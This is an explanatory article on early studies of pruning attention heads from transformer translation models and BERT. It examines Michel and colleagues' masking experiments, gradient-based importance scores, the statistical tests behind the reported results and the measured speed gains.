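# Early studies of pruning attention heads in translation models and BERT

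## What is an attention head, and what does removing one mean?

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind most machine translation and language models since 2017. Two research groups found that trained transformers could lose many of their heads and still score almost as well. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed up to 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, Google's language-understanding model, without changing the other weights or noticeably lowering the score. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoder of another translation model, which is the half that reads the source sentence. They removed 38 of its 48 heads and lost 0.15 points on the usual translation score, but they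 kept training the encoder while removing heads.

### A single head

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and every layer revises these vectors. Attention is the step that revises a token's vector using information from other tokens.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, describe this step in terms of queries, keys and values. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn a token's vector into three shorter ones: its query, its key and its value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view, which gives a large number where query and key point the same way. It divides each product by the square root of the key's length *d*. The scores then go through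 the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values under them:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all tokens in view)

output = weight₁ v₁ + weight₂ v₂ + … + weightₙ vₙ

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients so small that training stalls.

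Queries and keys settle where a head takes its information from. The values settle what it passes on.

### Why the heads of a layer add up

A layer runs its heads side by side on the same token vectors, each head with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues then lay the outputs end to end and multiply the long vector by one more learned matrix, the output matrix. With eight heads of 64 numbers each, the long vector has 512 entries and the output matrix 512 rows. The first 64 rows only ever meet numbers from head 1, the next 64 only numbers from head 2, and so on down. So one can cut the matrix into eight blocks of rows, multiply each head's output by its own block, and add the eight products. The result is the same:

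Concat(head₁, …, head₈) W = head₁W₁ + head₂W₂ + … + head₈W₈

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the two forms as a single equation. Michel and colleagues work with the sum because it makes removal easy to define. They multiply every term by 1, and to mask a head they change its multiplier to 0. Deleting the head's matrices instead produces the same output and saves some computation.

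This toy example traces how two heads update the vector for *barks* in the three-token sentence *the dog barks*. Each token vector has only two numbers.

Head 1 has scores of 0, 2.08 and 0 for the three tokens, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its values for the tokens are 1, 2 and 3, so its output is 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. Head 2 has scores of 0.69, 0 and 0, which give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its values are −2, 4 and 4, so its output is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If head 1's block of the output matrix is (1, 0.5) and head 2's is (−1, 2), head 1 contributes 2 × (1, 0.5) = (2, 1), head 2 contributes (−1, 2), and the two add up to (1, 3). Masking head 2 reduces the sum to (2, 1) without changing anything inside head 1.

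### What the layer does besides attention

The attention output does not replace the token's vector. A residual connection adds it to the vector that came into the layer. If *barks* came in as (3, 0), the sums are these:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Attention output | After adding (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Head 2 masked | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
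| Both heads masked | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

A normalisation step then brings the sum to a standard scale. Next, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. This network has its own residual connection and normalisation step.

This is why a silent head does not block the layer. Even in the bottom row of the table, *barks* still has a vector, and the feed-forward network still processes it. Voita and colleagues point out that when a layer has no heads left, only the residual connection links it to the layer below. Tokens then stop exchanging information at that layer, but not at others.

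Masking one head changes the output of heads in later layers, even though their matrices stay the same, because they compute their queries, keys and values from the altered vector.

### Three kinds of attention, three models

A translation transformer has two stacks of layers: an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. They use attention in three ways. In encoder self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence. In decoder self-attention, they all come from the translation so far, and the decoder sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The decoder has access to the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, since the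 residual connection around it carries the decoder's own vectors rather than the encoder's.

BERT has a single stack with self-attention only, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first pre-trained it on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden tokens and to tell whether one sentence really followed another. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained all its parameters further on labelled examples of a particular task. (The literature also speaks of "masking" for the hidden tokens in BERT's training and for the later positions in a decoder. Neither has anything to do with masking a head.)

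Most early results on removing heads come from models of three sizes. A third group, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, switched off heads in the smaller of Devlin and colleagues' two BERT models in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019).

| Model | Layers × heads × kinds of attention | Total heads | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-big | 6 × 16 × 3 | 288 | Michel and colleagues |
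| Transformer-base | 6 × 8 × 3 | 144 | Voita and colleagues |
| BERT-base | 12 × 12 × 1 | 144 | Michel and colleagues; Kovaleva and colleagues |

The big model translated English into French. Voita and colleagues trained base models from English into Russian, German and French, and did their pruning on English–Russian. A head is 64 numbers wide in all three sizes, so the larger models have more heads rather than wider ones. Percentages can mislead without the head counts behind them. Forty per cent of BERT-base's heads is about 58, and removing 38 of the translation model's 48 encoder heads is less drastic than it sounds because the decoder has another 96. Michel and colleagues also estimated that attention accounts for only about a third of all parameters in both of their models.

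### How much of a difference counts

BLEU, the translation score, runs from 0 to 100. It measures how close a machine translation comes to professional human translations by counting the share of its words and longer word sequences that also occur in them (Papineni, 2002). Single-word matches indicate that the translation conveys the content, and longer matches indicate fluency. Superfluous words lower the score because they match nothing, and a separate penalty applies to translations that are too short.

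BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of computing the score, mostly because people split the reference text into tokens differently. Michel and colleagues' English–French model scored 36.05 and Voita and colleagues' English–Russian model scored 29.6, so these scores are useful only as baselines for changes within each study.

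*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a sense of how large a change in BLEU must be before a reader would notice, by comparing score differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It estimates that a lead of 0.27 BLEU predicts human preference no better than chance, a lead of about 1 point predicts it 65% of the time, and a lead of 2.34 points predicts it 80% of the time. The kind of pair also matters a great deal. A 2-point lead matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. A pruned model and its parent are surely closer to the first case, so BLEU is probably a better guide here than its general reputation suggests, although losses of 0.1 or 0.2 remain very hard to interpret.

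A finding of no significant drop in BLEU does not show that a pruned model translates as well as the original. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 BLEU, so a test can easily miss a smaller loss. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked at pairs of competition systems whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly, and human judges still found one system better in half of those pairs. That share is likely lower when comparing a pruned model with its original, because the competition systems mostly came from different teams.

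BERT is usually measured by accuracy. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) draws the pairs from ten genres of English and puts only five of those genres in the training set. "Matched" scores come from those five genres and "mismatched" scores from the other five. Guessing gets about a third of the pairs right, while Devlin and colleagues report 84.6% for BERT-base on the matched test set.

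MultiNLI is also one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. The other tasks include judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples, while the paraphrase task MRPC has 3,700 and RTE, another entailment task, has 2,500.

A small change in score is less reliable when the test set is small. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest true difference between two strong models that a significance test would detect 80% of the time. The estimates were 0.67 percentage points on matched MultiNLI, 1.23 on RTE and 1.62 on MRPC. That is a net change of about 66 answers out of 9,796 on MultiNLI and about 28 out of 1,725 on MRPC. These figures are for the official test sets and the best models of 2020. The BERT pruning studies used validation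 sets, so the thresholds apply only roughly, but a gain or loss of half a point on one of the small tasks is weak evidence of a real difference.

### What "removing a head" can mean

Studies that all report removing or disabling heads did different things to their models, and the numbers depend on which.

Michel and colleagues replace the head's output with zeros, as in the toy case, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues keep the head running and fix all its attention weights at 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of tokens in the input. The head then outputs the plain average of all the values. This removes its learned attention pattern but keeps its values and its block of the output matrix in use. In the toy case, head 2 now gives (−2 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2 instead of 1. Its contribution becomes (−2, 4), and *barks* leaves the addition step as (3, 5). The intact layer gave (4, 3) and zeroing gave (5, 1),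 so here the two treatments move the vector equally far in opposite directions. Uniform attention is therefore not necessarily gentler than zeroing. It is also not pruning in the strict sense, since only the query and key matrices become unnecessary and the rest of the head has to stay.

If two heads supply much the same information, masking either one does little harm, but masking both may do a lot. So even if a model can spare each of many heads individually, it may not be able to spare them all together. Testing every combination is infeasible, because BERT-base alone has 2¹⁴⁴ of them, about 2 × 10⁴³. Studies that remove heads jointly therefore need a rule for the order, usually an importance score that estimates how much the model's error depends on each head.

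Perhaps the largest difference between pruning experiments is whether the model is retrained. Without retraining, the remaining weights stay as they were learned with the missing head present, so the experiment measures how much the finished model relies on that head. If the remaining weights can keep learning, other heads can take over the missing one's work. A good score is then evidence that some model with few heads can do the task, which is a different claim. Voita and colleagues ran experiments of this second type. They gave each head a gate, a learned multiplier that training can push to exactly zero, and trained the gates together with other weights.

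### Why use several heads at all?

A head produces one weighted average per token. If representing *barks* requires information from both its subject and another word, a single head has to split its weight between them, which blends their information together. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads, each of which can weight the words in the sentence differently.

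They also tested it on English–German translation. They trained versions of the base model with different numbers of heads, making the heads narrower as the number rose to keep the amount of computation the same. One head of width 512 scored 24.9 BLEU, four heads scored 25.5, eight and sixteen both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. The narrowness of the heads may partly explain the drop at thirty-two, since the eight-head model fell to 25.1 when its keys shrank from 64 numbers to 16. The gain from one head to eight is 0.9 points, the "almost 1 BLEU" that Voita and colleagues quote as the standard case for multiple heads. That gain is modest by the yardsticks above, though BLEU works best when comparing near-identical systems. Cutting the same model from six layers to two lowered the score by 2.1 points.

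Each of these models kept the same number of heads throughout training and afterwards. The 0.9 points therefore measure how much a model gains from training with eight heads, but they don't show whether it still needs all eight once trained. Michel (2020), in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, an article about the 2019 work, recalls that the group's first experiment was simply to remove heads from a good trained model and see what happened.

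## What happens when one head, or all but one in a layer, is removed?

There was good reason to expect that experiment to fail, because a network's weights settle during training with every head in place. Even if a head contributed only noise, the later layers would have adjusted to that noise and could not readjust to its absence without further training. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted that most translation researchers would have thought of dropping heads after training. But Michel recalls that when the group masked the heads of a fine-tuned BERT one by one and recorded each change in a spreadsheet, very few heads had any effect.

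### Masking one head at a time

Michel and colleagues masked each head in turn, restoring it before masking the next, and scored the model on a whole test set each time. They used an English–French translation model that other researchers had trained and released, and tested it on newstest2013, a collection of news articles. They also tested BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on the matched validation set. In both models, most removals changed the score little, and some raised it.

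The paper reports the effect of individually masking each of the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads, which are a third of its attention heads. For 73 of them, BLEU changed by 0.1 or less from its starting value of 36.05. The largest drop was 0.53, from masking a head in the first layer, and only three other heads lowered BLEU by more than 0.2 when masked. The largest gain was 0.24. Eight of the 96 changes were statistically significant at p < 0.01, and four of those were gains.

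The significance test was a paired bootstrap, which draws sentences at random from the test set, with repetition, to form a new test set and scores both the full and the masked model on it. After 1,000 draws, it counts how often each model scored higher. Because both models translate the same sentences, differences in sentence difficulty largely cancel out. This makes the test quite sensitive here, and it detected one gain of only 0.15 BLEU. Card and colleagues estimated a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU, but their estimate was based on pairs of separately built systems, which differ far more than a full model and the same model with one head masked.

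The four significant gains are odd, but chance probably explains some of them. With 96 tests at p < 0.01, about one would be significant even if no head mattered, so eight significant results are more than chance would normally produce. Still, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that comparisons among many models need a correction for the number of tests as well as pairing. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0001, and 1,000 resamples are too few to establish a probability that small. Card and colleagues also point out that when a test has little power, the effects that pass it tend to look larger than they are, because only samples that happen to show a large effect pass. A gain of 0.2 BLEU is therefore weak evidence that removing a head improves the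 model.

Of the 96 removals, 71 raised BLEU, mostly by a few hundredths. These increases are not 71 independent pieces of evidence that the encoder has too many heads, because all 96 comparisons use the same baseline. If the full model happened to score slightly low on newstest2013, every difference would shift upwards.

Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". The qualification matters, as the next experiment makes plain.

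### Keeping one head per layer

In the second experiment, they masked all but one head in a single attention layer. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result. This took 16 trials for each of the translation model's 18 attention layers (six for each of the three kinds of attention) and 12 trials for each of BERT's 12 layers.

When a layer worked with a single head, all the other layers still had all their heads. The translation model had 273 of its 288 heads left, and BERT had 133 of its 144.

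In nine of the translation model's 18 attention layers, the best single head did at least as well as all sixteen together. Six more layers lost less than 0.4 BLEU. The first encoder layer lost 1.31, the fifth encoder-decoder layer 1.55, and the last encoder-decoder layer 13.56, which takes the model from 36.05 down to about 22.5. Since these are the best of sixteen attempts, no other head in that last layer could have done better alone. (Encoder-decoder attention also turned out to be the most sensitive kind when the group pruned many layers together.)

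Reducing any one of BERT's twelve layers to a single head did not change accuracy significantly at p < 0.01. Accuracy rose by up to 0.1 percentage points for three layers and fell for the other nine, with the largest drops in layer 8 (0.72 points) and layer 9 (0.96 points).

The two experiments need to be interpreted separately because the effects of removing individual heads don't necessarily add up. In the second layer of the translation encoder, masking any one of the 16 heads did not lower BLEU, and the 16 changes sum to a gain of 1.12. If these effects were additive, cutting the layer to one head should have raised BLEU by about a point. Instead, it fell by 0.16, even when the head that gave the best score was kept. These heads probably supply much the same information.

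In the 2020 article, Michel named two limits of this experiment. Removing heads across the whole model would probably have a compounding effect, and the group had identified the best heads in hindsight, using the test set. The first concern was justified, because neither model could be reduced to one head in every layer without retraining or a large loss in performance.

### Choosing the head on the test data

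The NeurIPS reviewer praised the experiments, but their main complaint was that the single-head finding was an "oracle result". The best of the sixteen heads in each layer was chosen using the same sentences on which its score was reported, so part of that score is due to luck. Anyone who wanted to cut a layer down to one head would have to choose the head first and then test it on new text.

In its reply, which NeurIPS also published, the group said it had been surprised that any single head was enough, even one chosen on the same data used to score it. It nevertheless reran the experiment with separate data for choosing the head. For translation, it chose the head that did best on newstest2013 and scored it on newstest2014. For BERT, it chose the head on 5,000 training examples and scored it on the matched validation set. Each cell in the table gives the change in BLEU on newstest2013,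 followed by the change for the same head on newstest2014.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Encoder-decoder attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | +0.24 / +0.02 | −0.03 / +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.06 / +0.09 | +0.12 / −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.45 | +0.05 / −0.42 | +0.18 / 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | −0.24 / −0.60 | +0.17 / −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.02 / −0.32 | −1.55 / −2.75 | −0.04 / −0.66 |
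| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | −13.56 / −18.89 | +0.24 / −0.03 |

The reviewer was right that choosing heads in hindsight had made the translation results look better. Only four layers now show no loss, down from nine. Excluding the last encoder-decoder layer, the average change across the other 17 goes from −0.16 to −0.53. Some of this difference may come from the new test set rather than from the choice of head, since a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points.

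About half of the 18 layers still show no significant change. On newstest2014, a loss of 0.42 BLEU was significant but losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 were not, so a layer counted as unchanged may have lost about a third of a BLEU point. A loss that small would matter little to readers, if Kocmi and colleagues' comparison with human judgements is a guide. But "one head is enough" holds for these layers only if a loss of that size is acceptable.

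The new procedure changed the figures for BERT very little. They are identical in nine of the twelve layers, presumably because both procedures selected the same head, and at most 0.12 points lower in the other three.

The reviewer found the new results "very comforting" and adjusted the paper's score. The group had promised to clarify the claim, and the final abstract says that "some layers" can be reduced to one head, which the evidence supports. The body of the paper still says that one head suffices for "most layers", which is too strong for translation when the head is chosen on separate data. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' verdict, more carefully says that "in some cases a single head suffices".

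### Was the BERT test able to find a loss?

None of these results is significant, but BERT may still lose some accuracy if the test could not detect small losses. The matched validation set has 9,815 sentence pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MultiNLI)*, so layer 8's loss of 0.72 points is about 71 answers and layer 9's loss of 0.96 points is about 94.

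Michel and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. The calculation that follows is not theirs, and it assumes that the intact model gets 84% of the pairs right, which is close to Devlin and colleagues' figure. A standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the test had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. For a share of right answers it is

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 9,815) ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37 percentage points.

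*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for comparing two models. If their scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.37² + 0.37²), or about 0.52 points. A difference must be 2.58 times its standard error to reach p < 0.01, or about 1.35 points here. A real loss of 0.96 points falls below that threshold, so it would be consistent with the result the pruning paper reports.

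The scores of the intact and the reduced BERT are not independent, because both models answer the same sentence pairs, and a pair that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test uses this by looking at the change on each question. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference shrinks as the two models' answers agree more closely. Pairing can help considerably even when the models are unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where pairing alone reduces the smallest significant difference at p < 0.05 from 11 points to 8.

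For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which Card and colleagues describe. It ignores every question that both models get right and every question that both get wrong. Suppose that exactly one of the two BERTs is right on 490 pairs, about 5% of the total. A loss of 94 answers then means that the intact model alone is right on 292 of them and the reduced model alone on 198. If masking the heads made no difference to accuracy, the 490 should split about evenly. McNemar's statistic squares the gap and divides by the number of disagreements:

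94² ÷ 490 ≈ 18.0

The threshold for p < 0.01 is 6.6, so layer 9's loss would be clearly significant. Layer 8's would be too, at 71² ÷ 490 ≈ 10.3.

How far this applies to the actual experiment depends on how often the two models disagreed, which the paper does not report. The table gives the result for several possible disagreement rates.

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Smallest loss significant at p < 0.01 | Layer 8 (0.72) | Layer 9 (0.96) |
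|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.52 points | 1.35 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| Paired, only one model right on 10% of pairs | 0.32 | 0.82 | Not significant | Significant |
| Paired, on 5% | 0.23 | 0.58 | Significant | Significant |
| Paired, on 2% | 0.14 | 0.37 | Significant | Significant |

A paired test would have missed layer 9's loss only if the models disagreed in this way on more than about 13.6% of the pairs, which seems too high. Card and colleagues fitted a formula for this kind of disagreement to the predictions of ten strong models on GLUE tasks, and it predicts about 10.5% at BERT's level of accuracy. Because those were different models, BERT should disagree less with a copy of itself that lacks eleven heads in one layer.

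The paper does not specify whether its t-test for BERT was paired. Judging by the numbers, it appears not to have been. In a paired test, layer 9's loss would very probably have been significant, and layer 8's would have been too at any rate of disagreement below about 7.7%. With a correction for twelve tests and a 5% rate of disagreement, only layer 9's loss would still be significant.

The losses are still small, and it is remarkable that removing eleven of a layer's twelve heads lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. But the data do not support the claim that every BERT layer can be reduced to one head without losing accuracy. Comparing the two models' answers to the same 9,815 questions would settle this without a new experiment.

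### News, Reddit and unfamiliar genres

A head might also seem important or unimportant because of the particular texts in a test set. To check this, Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each model and compared each head's effect on the two datasets.

For translation they used English–French sentences from Reddit, taken from a collection Michel and Neubig had built the year before. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019) reports 1,020 test sentences in this direction, with peculiarities including spelling and grammatical errors, emoticons and profanities. *MTNT* (2018), the paper that introduced the collection, found these texts noisier by its measures than the usual news test sets. For BERT the second dataset was the mismatched half of MultiNLI's validation data, which covers genres absent from the training data.

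In both cases, the correlation between a head's effect on the first dataset and its effect on the second was above 0.5. The heads with the strongest effects on one dataset tended to have the same effect on the other. This is evidence that the first results were not accidents of the test set, because sampling noise in two separate sets of sentences would not be correlated.

However, a correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some scatter is unavoidable when most heads have a true effect close to zero, because their measured effects are mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. A few heads with large effects can also account for much of the correlation. The check is therefore more informative about the few heads that matter than about the many that seem not to, and it gives little reason to trust how those many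 heads rank against each other.

The effects also varied much more on the Reddit text than on the news. This could be because the model depends more on particular heads when the language is unfamiliar, or because BLEU is less stable on a small test set. The comparison is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Two datasets per model are slim evidence for Michel and colleagues' suggestion that the most important heads are "universally" important, especially since both datasets involve the same task (English-to-French translation for one model, judging entailment for the other). Both were also used to test the same trained weights. A model trained from a different random starting point might well have its important heads in other places.

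## How many heads can be removed at once without retraining?

The effect of removing each head alone poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. Suppose two heads in an entailment model carry the same signal. Each adds 1 to a total when the first sentence entails the second and 0 otherwise, and a later layer predicts entailment if the total is above 0.5. With both heads active, an entailment gives a total of 2. Masking either head leaves 1, which is still above 0.5, so every answer stays the same. Masking both leaves 0, so the model gets every entailment wrong.

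Masking heads one at a time can also overstate the effect of removing them together. If one head adds 3 to a total and another subtracts 3, masking either one changes the total by 3, but masking both leaves it unchanged.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, directly compared the effects of switching off units separately and together, though the units were neurons in the feed-forward networks rather than heads. The study tested 50 groups of 100 neurons in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In every group, the separate effects added up to an improvement, but switching off the whole group made the model worse in 45 of the 50. The effect of a single neuron was too small to measure reliably, so rounding may explain some of the mismatch. The effect of a single head is large enough to measure, but the effects of several heads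 may still not add up to their joint effect.

*Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (Gupta and Agrawal, 2020) describes two early methods for pruning weights that differ in whether they account for interactions between deletions. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1990, estimates how much deleting a weight would raise the loss, but ignores how that deletion changes the effect of deleting another. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, includes these interactions, which are substantial on most real datasets, but it requires too much computation for large networks.

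Since testing every combination of heads is infeasible, Michel and colleagues settled for scoring each head separately and removing the low scorers in stages.

### Scoring heads with a gradient

Write ξ for a head's multiplier (1 when active, 0 when masked) and L(ξ) for the model's loss on one example, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Removing the head costs L(0) − L(1). The multiplier could also take a value such as 0.99, and the derivative dL/dξ gives the rate at which the loss changes as the multiplier moves away from 1. Extending that slope in a straight line down to 0 gives a first-order estimate of the cost:

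L(0) − L(1) ≈ −dL/dξ, using the slope at ξ = 1

The importance score of head h is the size of this estimate, whatever its sign, averaged over many examples:

I_h = average of |dL/dξ_h|

Because ξ multiplies the head's contribution to the layer's output, the derivative is the dot product of that contribution with the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. In the toy example with *the dog barks*, head 2 contributed (−1, 2) to the vector for *barks*. If the gradient there is (0.3, 0.1), the derivative is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so masking the head should raise the loss by about 0.1. For a real sentence, the derivative is the sum of these dot products over all the tokens.

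One forward and one backward pass per example give the derivatives for all heads. According to Michel's 2020 article, measuring the true differences would take one forward pass for each head plus one for the intact model, or 289 passes per example for the translation model. The group also computed the scores on separate data, using training data for BERT and the news test sets of 2009 to 2012 for translation, so it no longer chose heads based on the sentences it used for the final score.

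Michel and colleagues took the method from image recognition. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had derived the same estimate for removing feature maps, which are parallel units in the layers of an image network. Their derivation assumes that the parts of a network are independent, which they acknowledge isn't true. The score therefore doesn't solve the problem of duplicate heads.

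The formula needs the absolute value because derivatives of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. Suppose a head's derivative is +0.4 on one sentence and −0.4 on another. Masking the head should lower the loss on the first sentence by about 0.4 and raise it on the second by the same amount. The average of the absolute values is 0.4, but the plain average is 0, which would put this head among the first to be removed.

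Such cancellation is normal in a trained model. If a head's average derivative were clearly positive or negative, training would already have reduced the loss by making the head's output a little weaker or stronger. Molchanov and colleagues make this point about gradients in general, noting that by the end of training the signed estimate averages out to about zero, while the average of its absolute value still reflects how much the estimate varies between examples. A head with a high score therefore matters a lot on individual examples, even if its good and bad effects balance out.

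### Removing ten per cent at a time

Raw scores differ in scale from layer to layer, so the group followed Molchanov and colleagues and divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. If one layer has two heads with scores of 3 and 4, and another has two with 0.03 and 0.04, both layers end up with 0.6 and 0.8. In one of Molchanov and colleagues' image networks, this step raised the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effect of removal from 0.14 to 0.73.

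However, normalising discards information about which layers matter most. Cutting the translation model's last encoder-decoder layer to its best head lowered BLEU by more than 13 points, but the heads in that layer get no extra protection. On the other hand, the top head in a layer of 16 always has a normalised score of at least 0.25, so the procedure is unlikely to remove every head in a layer early on.

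The group then masked the lowest-scoring 10% of all heads, tested the model, masked the next 10%, and so on. Each step removed about 29 heads from the translation model or 14 from BERT.

Recalculating the scores between steps makes a difference, and the paper is not explicit about whether this was done. The duplicate heads show why it matters. Let *s* be their total, and let the loss on an entailment be ln(1 + e^(5 − 10s)), a standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier with its threshold at 0.5.

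| Active heads | Total | Loss | Score of each active head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.0000003 | 0.000003 |
| One | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.067 |
| None | 0 | 5.0 | – |

While both heads are active, both scores are nearly zero, so a ranking made at the start would put the two heads next to each other as the first to be removed. If the ranking is redone after one head is removed, the other head's score is more than 20,000 times higher. That is still far below 5.0, the actual increase in loss from removing it, because the score assumes the slope at ξ = 1 stays constant, while the loss rises more steeply as ξ falls. But the higher score may be enough to keep the head from being pruned.

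Hugging Face's *run bertology*, a script partly adapted from the group's code, recalculates all the head scores after each step with the chosen heads masked. It stops once the model's performance has fallen below a set fraction of its original level. Recalculating doesn't help if two heads that duplicate each other are removed in the same step.

### How far the two models could go

Michel and colleagues could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before they saw a noticeable drop in performance. In each case that is about 58 heads, which leaves 230 in the translation model and 86 in BERT. Performance falls sharply in both models when more heads are removed. The paper gives no significance tests for these results, so "noticeable" is a looser standard than the one the group applied to single heads.

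The translation model's BLEU score falls so steeply that the standard chosen for an acceptable loss hardly matters after the first few pruning steps. Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, read the curve as a loss of about 3 BLEU with 40% of the heads removed and about 10 with 60% removed. The starting score was 36.05, so the pruned models score roughly 33 and 26. Judging by Kocmi and colleagues' comparison of metric scores with human judgements, most readers would probably prefer the intact model's translations to those of the model without 40% of its heads.

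BERT could lose more heads on some other tasks. The group fine-tuned it separately on three smaller GLUE datasets and could then remove up to 60% of the heads for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and up to 50% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences are paraphrases. A review's sentiment may depend on a few words, which would make attention less necessary. But detecting paraphrases requires comparing two sentences, much as MultiNLI does, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The paraphrase test set is also so small that a one-point drop could easily be mistaken for noise.

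### Why the single-head ranking did worse

Michel and colleagues also tried pruning heads in the order given by their single-head removals. This order had an unfair advantage because it came from the same test data as the final scores, but the gradient score still gave better results. One NeurIPS reviewer didn't understand how ranking heads by the metric of interest could do worse, and the published paper doesn't explain it.

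Noise is probably part of the reason. Most single removals barely changed the score, so the ranking of the apparently harmless heads is close to random, and the first heads removed all come from that group. Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, while the loss changes as soon as the right answer becomes less probable.

Another likely reason is the sign of the change in loss. Molchanov and colleagues avoided estimation error by measuring exactly how the loss of a bird-classifying network changed when they removed each feature map. They then compared two fixed orders for removing the maps without retraining. One began with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. The other began with those whose removal changed the loss least in either direction, and it gave higher accuracy on the training data. Their explanation is that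 a removal that greatly lowers the loss still greatly disturbs the network, and the disturbances accumulate.

The single-head ranking presumably has the same weakness. Pruning in that order would start with the head whose removal raised BLEU by 0.24, but a change that large, if real, is a sign that the rest of the model depends on that head's output.

### When do the spare heads appear?

The group repeated the joint pruning on a smaller German–English model with eight heads per layer, this time after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They did not train the pruned copies further, so this is still pruning without retraining, applied to snapshots taken during the model's training.

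After one or two epochs of training, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, so removing 10% of the heads lowered the score by about 10%. Michel and colleagues infer that all heads are about equally important at that stage. By the third epoch, the heads had begun to separate into useful and redundant ones. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score.

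This is a much looser standard than "no noticeable impact". A model with a score of 30 could lose 3 to 4.5 points and still meet it. The paper singles out the tenth epoch, and a reviewer asked why the tenth rather than, say, the sixth.

The result suggests that models acquire redundancy during training. The group compared this to a theory that networks first fit their data and then compress what they have learned, but did not test the connection. The experiment covered only one training run of one small model, so it is hard to know how early the divide would appear in other models or runs.

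### Speed

Masking a head saves no time, so the group measured speed by deleting half of BERT's heads and timing the model on MultiNLI. The table gives the examples processed per second on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, for different batch sizes (the number of examples processed together).

| Batch size | All 144 heads | 72 heads | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 2.7% |
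| 16 | 114.0 | 134.0 | 17.5% |
| 64 | 124.7 | 146.6 | 17.5% |

At the two smaller batch sizes, the speedup is about as large as the variation between runs. The graphics card probably has spare capacity at these sizes, so reducing its work does not save time.

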